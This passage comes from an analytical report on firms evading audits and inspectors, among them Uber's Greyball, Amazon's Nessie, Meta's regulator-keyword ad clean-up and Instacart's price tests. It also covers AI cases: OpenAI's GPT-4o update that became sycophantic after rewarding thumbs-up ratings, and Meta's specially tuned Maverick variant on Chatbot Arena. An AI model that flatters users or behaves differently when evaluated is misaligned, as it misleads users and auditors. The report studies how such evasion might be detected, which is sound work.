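The admission covered two weeks in 2014. The city also wanted to know whether Uber or Lyft had evaded inspectors after April 2015, when both were becoming a normal part of the city's transport. Neither company admitted to doing so, so the Bureau of Transportation searched its own records for signs of evasion. Its officers had used two methods to carry out more than 3,500 field inspections of taxis and ride-hailing cars since the pilot scheme began.

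On the street, an officer posed as a customer, ordered a car through the app and took a short ride, checking the driver's conduct and credentials and the vehicle. At the airport, an officer could walk up to any driver waiting for passengers in the holding lot and inspect them there. Airport inspections did not use the app, and the company could not choose which driver the officer met.

The city reasoned that a company that recognised an officer's account might send its best and most experienced drivers. If so, the drivers officers hailed through the app would do better than those they approached at the airport. The airport lot gave the city a second source, meaning evidence of the system's behaviour that the deployer cannot tailor to the auditor.

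The Bureau compared the two groups by how often they failed an inspection, which items they failed on, the drivers' ages and how long the drivers had driven for the company. It found no marked difference and concluded that there was no evidence of evasion by either company after April 2015. But it wrote that this did not prove that nobody had used such a tool, because "it is inherently difficult to prove a negative".

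This caution was justified by more than the sample size. The comparison was designed to detect favourable treatment of officers, but in 2014 Uber had refused officers rides. When a driver cancels on an officer, no inspection takes place, so refusals cannot affect the failure rate of completed inspections. To find them, the city would have had to compare how often officers' and other riders' bookings fell through.

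The Bureau looked for cancelled rides in the 246 passenger complaints it had received about all taxi and ride-hailing companies. It wanted to find customers who could not get a ride, particularly in poorer or higher-crime neighbourhoods. Complaints are a reasonable way to look for that kind of discrimination, but they come mostly from ordinary riders, so a switch that affected only inspectors would hardly show up in them.

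The second source was also less independent than it looked. The companies supplied the figures for age and length of service. Uber said that it kept no record of drivers' past ratings, so the city could not check whether its officers had been getting Uber's highest-rated drivers. The app could not detect an airport inspection, but inspections happened regularly at a fixed place, the holding lot, so a company could have kept its worst drivers away from it.

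Despite these gaps, the design is good. It needs no access to the company's code, uses inspections the city was already carrying out, and would probably have exposed a crude scheme to send inspectors better drivers. The smallest difference it could have detected depends on the number of inspections in each group.

### Amazon's Project Nessie

According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Amazon varied its behaviour under Project Nessie by date, rather than by person as with Greyball. The agency and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported at the time that most of the passages about Nessie were blacked out in the first public version of the lawsuit. The less redacted version of the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), dated 2 November, gives the details. No court has yet tested these allegations at trial, though some rest on quotations from Amazon's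 own documents.

Many online shops use software to match Amazon's prices, and Amazon used Nessie to exploit this. Suppose Amazon and a rival both sell a blender for $40. If Amazon raises its price to $44 and the rival's software matches it, shoppers who compare the two will find no better offer, and Amazon can keep the higher price. If the rival stays at $40, Amazon loses sales. Nessie predicted how likely the cheapest competing shop was to match an increase, and Amazon raised the price when a match was likely.

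Rivals often took some time to follow, and until they did, Amazon charged more than they did. Amazon decided the risk was worth taking if other shops followed at least 20% of the time. The FTC says that, by Amazon's own calculations, Nessie brought in more than $1 billion in additional profit from 2016 to 2018. In April 2018 alone, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie, for a total of almost $194 million.

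Amazon normally ran its Nessie algorithm around the clock but switched it off during the holiday shopping season and its annual Prime Day sale. The FTC's complaint quotes the reason as "increased media focus and customer traffic". Afterwards Amazon switched Nessie back on and used it more widely. In January 2017 Amazon applied it to twice as many products as before the 2016 holidays, to "recapture the lost [profit] opportunity". The FTC says Amazon turned Nessie on or off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019.

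If this is right, pausing the algorithm reduced the harm by less than the length of the pause would suggest, because Amazon made up at least some of the lost profit afterwards. A price survey in December would have missed the algorithm entirely, and its results would have been least representative of prices in January.

A survey at another time of year could also have missed Nessie's price increases. Nessie worked by getting other shops to match Amazon's prices, so comparing shops would have revealed an increase only in the interval before a rival followed. According to the complaint, Amazon also limited the number of products under Nessie at any time and rotated them to reduce the risk of a backlash from customers. Someone who tracked a fixed basket of goods might therefore have seen a few prices rise and fall, as Amazon's prices ordinarily do.

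As the FTC describes it, Nessie was switched off at times of year when more people were likely to be looking. This is closer to limiting exposure than to detecting a test, because Amazon could not tell from the date whether an inspector was present.

### Amazon's account and the state of the case

Amazon does not deny that Nessie existed. Its spokesman Tim Doyle said in a statement reported by GeekWire that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes this tool". The company says Nessie was meant to stop its automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. It also says the tool ran on a subset of products, did not work as intended, and was scrapped years ago.

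The two sides thus disagree about what Nessie was for and whether it worked. The pauses do not settle the matter, because the quoted reason for them is ambiguous. "Media focus" suggests that Amazon wanted to avoid attention. "Customer traffic" could suggest the same, since more shoppers might notice, but a shop also has an ordinary commercial reason to keep prices low in its busiest weeks, when customers are comparing offers. The FTC interprets the pauses as an attempt to avoid attention, saying that Amazon turned Nessie back on "when it thinks that no one is watching". The surrounding documents may show which interpretation is correct.

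Amazon asked the court to dismiss the FTC's Nessie claim, arguing in part that it no longer used the algorithm and that there was no sign it would soon resume. The FTC can seek an injunction only against conduct that is happening, about to happen or likely to recur. The agency replied that Amazon had paused Nessie in 2019 only because regulators were investigating, and that in January 2022 a senior executive, Doug Herrington, had asked about using "our old friend Nessie" again, perhaps with new targeting.

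Judge John Chun sided with the FTC on this point. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024) holds that Amazon's past actions, as alleged, show "capability and willingness to turn Project Nessie back on". A company that has repeatedly switched a feature off and on may therefore find it harder to argue that the latest pause resolves the matter. Chun also rejected Amazon's argument that the claim failed because matching a competitor's price is legal without an agreement between the companies. He held that the FTC could still win by proving an anticompetitive purpose, and that it had alleged enough facts to try. A judge must assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that they are.

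In March 2025 Judge Chun permanently dismissed New Jersey and Pennsylvania's claim that Amazon should have told shoppers about Nessie. In the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Counts XIV, XV, and XIX* (2025), he found that neither state's law required Amazon to disclose Nessie to consumers, and called Nessie "a predictive pricing tool rather than an agreement". The ruling did not affect the FTC's own claim. American carmakers have to declare their emission-control devices, but Amazon had no comparable duty, so the FTC had to reconstruct Nessie from internal records.

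Those records are in dispute. In February 2026 the FTC asked the court to assume that Amazon executives had used self-deleting messages on Signal, a chat app, to hide evidence about the company's pricing rules. Amazon replied that it had never hidden anything. In July the court ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had withheld as confidential legal advice, and called for a new review of what else it might be withholding. Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* lists both episodes. They concern the case as a whole, and it is unclear whether any of the missing messages dealt with Nessie.

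Chun will hear the case without a jury. A scheduling order set the trial for 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that both sides answered each other's last major pretrial motions on 25 November 2026 and that replies are due on 23 December. The trial date could still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes an argument over whether a delay to a separate Californian trial should also delay this one.

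### Meta's Ad Library

Search terms are central to Meta's case. In December 2025, Reuters published an investigation (republished in full by Carrier Management) based on internal Meta documents from the previous four years. In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about the many scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and thought it could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue.

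Regulators were judging Meta by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. One internal document called this a "simple test" of how well the company was handling scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent from both the library and the platforms. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and in the last four days of the effort they found none.

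A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. It is unknown whether the clean-up influenced that decision, and the relevant ministry declined to comment. Meta then added the tactic to what the documents call a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators, which it has used in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. For each country, staff compiled a long list of keywords "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

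Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that removing scam ads was not misleading. He argued that because Meta also took the ads off its platforms, fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. He added that users' reports of scams had fallen by half in the past year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

Both descriptions may be partly right, which makes the case hard to classify. Greyball treated inspectors differently from ordinary passengers. In Japan, once Meta had deleted an ad, no one could see it, including regulators. Because Meta served no special version to officials and each deletion protected real users, the deletions were not conditional deployment in the usual sense.

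The problem is how Meta chose which ads to delete. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running in a country, and regulators' keyword searches find 500 of them. If the company deletes those 500, the regulators' count falls to zero even though 9,500 scam ads are still running. Stone's statement is still true in this example, because there are fewer scam ads than before. But a regulator who relied on the library would badly underestimate how many remain.

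The documents give some support to this reading. They describe the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A team that only wanted to reduce fraud would have had less reason to care who was searching. But the terms regulators use are also likely to turn up obvious scams, so they are a sensible place for a fraud team to start.

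Meta also changed the library so that searches show only active ads by default, which leaves out ads it has already blocked. When an ad comes up in a search, Meta's systems now check it against the rules again, which gives the company another chance to remove ads its filters missed. This second change comes closest to a test-detecting switch, because only ads that come up in a search get the extra check.

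Whether Meta's conduct fits Ferrara's definition of a defeat device for AI would depend on whether scams were rarer in regulators' searches than in what users saw. Reuters does not report a measurement of this. A regulator could measure it by sampling ads at random from the feeds of a panel of users, or by searching for words that Meta has no reason to expect.

The documents also describe a separate effect that depends on the user's country. Taiwan made Meta verify all advertisers, and Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. But Meta's advertising system then showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries. One document from March 2025 acknowledged that the harm moved along with the revenue. A regulator in Taipei who looked only at local ads would see the drop in scam ads but could not tell how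 much of it came from moving those ads to users elsewhere.

### How far the evidence goes in each case

Uber admitted what it had done and why. Although this is the best documented of the three cases, the company is still the main source on how far the scheme went. The city could identify the owners of the tagged accounts, and its officers knew that their rides had fallen through, but the number of tags, the dates and the removal in April 2015 come from Uber's records.

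Amazon accepts that it ran a pricing algorithm called Nessie but disputes its purpose. The FTC could legally demand internal documents, so its quotations are probably accurate. But it is a party to the case and chose short extracts that suit its argument. "Increased media focus and customer traffic" is part of a sentence, and the rest of the document might make it look better or worse for Amazon. At the trial, the company can supply the missing context and witnesses can explain what they meant.

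Meta's case has had no such procedure. Reuters saw and quoted documents from several sources and departments, but nobody has questioned the writers under oath. Stone confirmed that Meta's teams regularly check the Ad Library for scam ads, which is an important part of the story. The motive and the effect on regulators' view of the problem remain in dispute. The motive may have varied between teams, since staff in finance, legal, public policy and safety all wrote some of the documents.

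### Why known cases give no rate

The public learned of these cases through a newspaper investigation, a government agency's demand for documents, and a leak. No outsider's test exposed the change in behaviour, although Portland's officers did record a symptom of it. A scheme that never attracted a reporter, a lawsuit or an unhappy employee would not be on the list. If outsiders eventually hear of half of all such schemes, three known cases suggest about six in total, and if they hear of one in a hundred, about 300. The cases don't show which estimate is closer.

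For Portland's audit, the city's Bureau of Transportation surveyed 60 other agencies in the United States, but only 17 replied. Seven had suspected a ride-hailing company of using Greyball or similar software against them, and four said they had evidence. One agency's evidence was only an impression that drivers took twice as long to arrive for undercover inspectors.

Seven out of 17 is 41%, but this is not a reliable estimate for cities in general. The survey went out shortly after the New York Times story, and agencies were given a description of Greyball before being asked whether they had suspected anything like it. Agencies with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, the figure could be too low, because only eight of the 17 carried out street inspections, and agencies that never order rides can't notice cancellations.

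The known cases are probably also unusual in kind. Each company had to single out officials or busy periods by tagging accounts, scheduling pauses or compiling keywords, which left records that an investigator or journalist could later find. A company that exposed a small random share of users to a harmful behaviour would need none of these steps, and its records would look like those of any other product experiment.

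## A/B tests and temporary settings on live platforms

Companies run A/B tests mostly to find out which version of a product works better, but a test on a small group can also keep a harmful version away from almost everyone who might report it. A temporary setting can also mislead an outsider if it changes while they are measuring. There is no evidence that Facebook, Instacart or OpenAI used the tests and settings described here to avoid scrutiny, but each one affected what an outsider could have found.

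### How an A/B test assigns users

Suppose a company wants to try a new version of a chatbot on 1% of its users. A common method is to feed each account's ID and the name of the test into a hash function, a calculation whose results look random but never change for the same input. The server divides the result by 1,000 and keeps the remainder:

slot = hash(account ID, test name) mod 1,000.

Accounts in slots 0 to 9 get the new version, and the rest keep the old one. The calculation gives a returning user the same slot every time, so the company doesn't have to store a list of who gets which version. Changing the test name reshuffles the accounts, so the same person can get the new version in one test and the old version in another.

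Keeping the assignment fixed avoids confusing users with a button that moves on every visit. It also helps the company trace the many effects that take weeks to appear. If someone who had seen both versions stopped using the product, the company couldn't tell which version was responsible. Services that people can use without an account often rely on a browser cookie instead, so a visitor who deletes the cookie may get a new slot.

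An outsider with one account therefore can't find other versions by repeating a question. Someone who asks the chatbot the same question 500 times gets 500 answers from the same version, and usually nothing on the screen shows which version it is or that a test is running.

The company, though, can compare both groups' results. If people with the new version complain more or write gloomier messages, the difference shows up in the averages, even if it is too small for any one user to notice. The company can then withdraw the version before it reaches anyone else. But outsiders may never learn of the harm unless the company publishes the result.

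### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Facebook did publish one such result. For a week in January 2012, it altered the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them, to see whether emotions spread through what friends post. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that they do. Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were academics.

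The researchers ran two experiments in parallel. In one, Facebook left some positive posts out of people's feeds, and in the other it left out some negative ones. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. The chance that Facebook would omit a given post ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the user's ID. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what users wrote.

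When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest standardised effect (*d*) was 0.02, a difference of a fiftieth of a standard deviation between the two groups' averages.

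Only a very large experiment can detect an effect that small. With *n* people in each group, the test statistic is roughly

z ≈ d × √(n/2),

and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. Each group had about 155,000 people who posted during the week, which gives a *z* of about 5.6. An outsider with 100 accounts in each group would get about 0.14, which is indistinguishable from noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the outsider would need some 39,000 accounts per group and would also have to know which account was in which group.

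Kramer and colleagues argued that tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale. They calculated that even the smallest effect, with a *d* of 0.001, would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. But counting words is a crude measure of mood. People may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different, so the experiment is better evidence about what people write than about how they feel.

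The public learned of the experiment from the paper, more than two years after it took place, and many people were angry that Facebook had not asked its users. The paper argued that users had given informed consent because everyone who opens an account agrees to Facebook's data use policy. It also noted that users could still find the omitted posts on their friends' own pages.

PNAS responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. The journal normally expects researchers to follow the US federal policy on human subjects, which usually calls for informed consent and a chance to opt out. Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow that policy. Cornell University, where the academics had worked, had decided that its own review rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The editors stood by their decision to publish but were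 concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected consent and the chance to opt out.

Kramer gave a scientific and a commercial reason for the experiment in a public Facebook post. The team wanted to test the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and was also concerned that gloomy posts might put people off visiting the site. Facebook is unlikely to have been trying to avoid scrutiny, since it let its own employee publish the findings. The objection to the experiment is that users had no say, and it would apply just as much if Facebook had found no effect.

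### Emergency settings during the 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared the platforms' usual algorithm-ranked feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Andrew Guess works. All of them had consented, unlike the people in Kramer's experiment.

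The newest-first feed did not significantly change how polarised people were, but it did change what they saw. Iyer (2023) summarises the Facebook results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher in the newest-first feed than in the ranked feed, while exposure to uncivil content was almost half lower. Measured against the newest-first feed, the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content, which made Facebook's algorithm look like a fairly good filter.

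But Meta changed the algorithm partway through the study. Around the election, it introduced 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary emergency changes meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible while claims of voter fraud were spreading. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the original paper had not reported these changes, even though they altered the feed used as its control condition.

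Bagchi's team used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets over about a year. Untrustworthy outlets' share of these views in the ranked feed fell by around 24% after the election, and the emergency measures could have had an effect until 8 March 2021. A considerable part of the 40.9% difference might therefore have come from these measures rather than the usual algorithm.

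A rough calculation suggests that, without the emergency measures, the ranked feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, instead of the published 41%. If the newest-first feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content, the ranked feed contained 59.1 on average. The measures were in place for 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% on those days and did not affect the newest-first feed, the ranked feed would have contained about 68 units without them. On these assumptions, the usual algorithm still filtered out some untrustworthy content, but less than the published figure suggests.

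The true effect could be quite different from 24%. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that they defined untrustworthy content differently from the original study and that the two periods do not match exactly. Election misinformation may also have surged at the time. If so, there was more of it to suppress, and the measures' effect may have been larger.

Random assignment ensured that the two groups were alike and lived through the same weeks, so the comparison between their feeds was fair for those weeks. But it could not make the ranked feed of November 2020 representative of the ranked feed at other times. Guess's team had registered its plans in advance, but platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

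The original authors replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers shouldn't apply the result to other periods. They had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, and they maintained that their overall conclusions stood. Meta told Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, which had published the study, that the company had been forthcoming about the measures. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports both replies.

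Michael Wagner, the independent observer appointed by the project, gave Thorp a more mixed account, saying that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The paper could therefore have omitted the changes without anyone concealing them. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of the collaboration, says that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. *Science* ran an editorial alongside the criticism. Thorp wanted readers of the paper to know of the concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

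The criticism applies more to the findings about what people saw than to those about what they believed. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes another experiment from the same election, which cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources in their feeds by about 70% and found no measurable effect on a range of prespecified outcomes. Given that result, correcting the 40.9% figure would probably not have revealed a large effect on attitudes. But both experiments lasted only a few months, so neither rules out slower effects.

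There is no evidence that Meta introduced the measures to influence the study. It had an obvious reason to act in November 2020, and the measures applied to ordinary users as well as participants. Bagchi's team praised the measures and would have liked Meta to keep them. According to their paper, some employees said the company dropped them for the sake of growth, which would explain why the measures ended but not why they began. However, a company that wanted to look good during a study could introduce similar temporary measures, and the researchers' results would look much the same. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, list the 2020 study among the practical difficulties of auditing and treat deliberate manipulation separately.

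Researchers can avoid part of the problem by changing the feed themselves. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the posts that 1,256 people saw on X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, without X's cooperation. They chose how and when to alter the feed, but X still supplied the posts, so a change to its algorithm during those ten days could still have affected the results.

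### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, ran A/B tests on prices, which outsiders exposed by comparing what different shoppers were shown. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative investigated with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news outlet, and describes the work in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In September 2025 the three groups asked volunteers to put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their Instacart baskets at the same time and send in screenshots of the prices.

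A single shopper could not have found the tests this way. A customer who sees eggs at $4.59 today and $4.79 tomorrow may just have seen a price rise. Because dozens of volunteers checked the same shop at the same moment, neither a change over time nor a difference between branches could explain the different prices. The researchers also had most volunteers select pickup so that delivery wouldn't affect the price. They ran four sessions by video call and a fifth with everyone in one Washington conference room, and the results of the fifth were no different from the others.

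437 people took part, but the researchers could use only 193 submissions. Many of the others were missing screenshots or showed the wrong products, such as an 18-ounce box of Cheerios instead of the 8.9-ounce one. The researchers found more than one price for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79.

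The pattern of prices was more revealing than the size of the gaps. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all the shoppers fell into seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. About a quarter had the cheapest basket, at $81.24, and 5% had the most expensive, at $86.78. Fixed assignment to a set of price tests would produce groups like these, whereas slow updates or errors would have produced a messier mixture.

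Basket totals varied by about 7% on average, which Groundwork Collaborative equated to about $1,200 a year for a family of four. That figure is best understood as the gap between a family that always gets the most expensive basket and one that always gets the cheapest. A typical family would lose less than that relative to paying the average price, and some of the differences would cancel out if its test group changed from one test to the next.

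The researchers also found that shoppers offered the same price were sometimes shown different discounts. At one Safeway, every volunteer could buy a bottle of Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. An auditor who recorded only the final price would have missed the difference.

Instacart said that ten retailers used the tests, that it assigned customers at random and that it did not use personal or demographic data. The volunteers' results are consistent with random assignment. Their age, income, gender, race and past use of Instacart did not explain the price differences, although 193 people spread over five shops are too few to rule out a small effect. Instacart also said that most customers saw the standard price. That may be true, but the most common price could also be the highest. In Seattle, 62% of the volunteers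 saw a box of Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest of its four prices.

Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set prices on Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge to cover its own costs. It had been testing how large that charge should be, and said those tests had ended.

On 22 December 2025, 13 days after the findings came out, Instacart stopped all price tests by retailers on its platform. It said the tests had "missed the mark for some customers", according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Retailers and food brands can still test different discounts and promotions, so two customers may still pay different amounts. In October 2026 the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to explain how they set prices. James (2026), in *Full list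 of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, notes that this is a general inquiry and not a finding that any of them broke the law.

The tests were meant to find out what customers would pay, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), and to make money from the answer. Instacart advertised that its pricing software could raise a shop's sales by 1% to 3%, and its website told retailers that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." This shows that Instacart knew customers would not notice, but it doesn't show that the company was hiding the tests from regulators. Instacart had described the software publicly, and volunteers who had just opened accounts saw the test prices like anyone else.

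### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Instacart learned from its tests which prices brought in more money. OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, found that users liked it, and released it to everyone. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

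OpenAI believes several changes to the model's training combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People often like answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably weakened the effect of another reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. These results were also good, but all three measures go up when a model pleases people, so flattery would have raised them if users enjoyed it.

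OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, an exercise it calls a "vibe check". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company relied on the favourable numbers instead, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the new version of ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could tell that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An auditor who tested ChatGPT on 23 April and again on 30 April would have got the older version both times. An auditor who tested on that Monday might have got either version, and the newer one would already have had a different system prompt than on Saturday.

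Later reporting describes a stronger internal warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that a version internally named "HH" won the A/B tests because people came back to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. In both accounts, staff had doubts and the company gave more weight to the A/B results, but the accounts differ on whether anyone had identified sycophancy as the problem.

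If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI mainly failed to measure the right thing. If they had named the problem, OpenAI released a model with a known fault because users kept coming back. The investigation also found that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. This makes a commercial motive more plausible, though a company can also sincerely take return visits as a sign that its product is useful.

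Neither account suggests that OpenAI restricted the test to a small group to hide the model from outsiders. But OpenAI did make the change harder to follow. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it included too little information in its release notes. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It also said it would block a release over problems such as sycophancy or deception even when the A/B results look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers who know they have a new version can look for faults in it, while people in an ordinary A/B test have no reason to look.

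## AI models that differ by version, region or customer

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update reached every ChatGPT user within two days. Some other AI systems have continued to differ by audience, with the developer giving one version to a public leaderboard, a group of countries or a class of customer, and another to everyone else.

### The Maverick that Meta ranked and the one it released

Many people in the AI industry judge models by Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that an organisation called LMArena runs. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each contestant's skill from who beat whom. If *S* is a model's score, then on the Arena's scale

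P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of its contests.

Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025. Willison's *Llama 4* reproduces the announcement, which credited "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model with a score of 1417. That score briefly put Meta second on the leaderboard. The version of Maverick that developers could download was not the one that had earned it.

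Outside researchers found this out by reading Meta's documentation. According to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, the fine print described the ranked version as "optimized for conversationality". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena then said that Meta had misread its policy and should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the contests, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and said it was changing its rules.

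The contests showed that voters had been rewarding the experimental version's style. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version consistently wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The downloadable version did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena scored it.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's favour that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta did not say that the score didn't apply to the model people could download.

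Ferrara calls Maverick the cleanest documented case of a switch triggered by metadata, because queries from the leaderboard went to a version that the public did not have. It is debatable whether Meta concealed the swap, which Ferrara's definition requires. A regulator would probably have to clear Meta if it accepted any published wording as disclosure, but probably not if it asked what an ordinary reader of the announcement would believe about the 1417 score.

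LMArena could check how the released version of Maverick performed because Meta had published its weights, so anyone could run it. If a model is available only through its developer's servers, a leaderboard's operators have to trust the developer about which version they are ranking.

### Private tests before the public score

Meta had tried many other models on the Arena before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected random contests from the site between January and March 2025 and looked for models with private aliases. They counted 27 from Meta, all in March, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. They found none from academic labs, and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred.

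This practice inflates scores even if the models are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it contains some luck. If a developer tests *N* variants and keeps the one with the highest estimated score, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k],

where β̂_k is the estimated skill of any single variant. The winner is likely to have been luckier than average as well as better.

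Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two copies of their own model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high. A 21-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of contests, but near the top of a crowded leaderboard it can move a model up several places.

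Real variants also differ in quality, so a developer can gain more by choosing among them. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The paper is less clear about the size of the gain in its simulation, which it gives as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

Private testing can be reasonable, because developers usually finish with several candidate models and can choose between them by asking people which one they prefer. Singh and colleagues accept that private tests have valid uses, and propose a public limit on how many variants a developer can test at a time, for example three, with every score published permanently. If a developer releases the winning variant, its users at least get the model that voters liked, and only the part of the score due to luck is misleading, but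 Maverick's users did not get the winning variant.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticises. They began the study after noticing that the Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones. This gives them a motive to find unfairness, though the count of private models does not depend on what they consider unfair.

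The researchers also found that developers can use data from the Arena to do better on it. When the Arena tests a model through the developer's own API, the developer can collect the prompts that visitors write. In an experiment with a fixed training budget, the researchers raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. A developer that is tested often can therefore learn what scores well on the test without building any switch.

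### Grok's limits by payment and by country

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok has an account on Musk's social network X, where users can publicly ask it to edit a picture. *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* (Belanger, 2026) cites reports of thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

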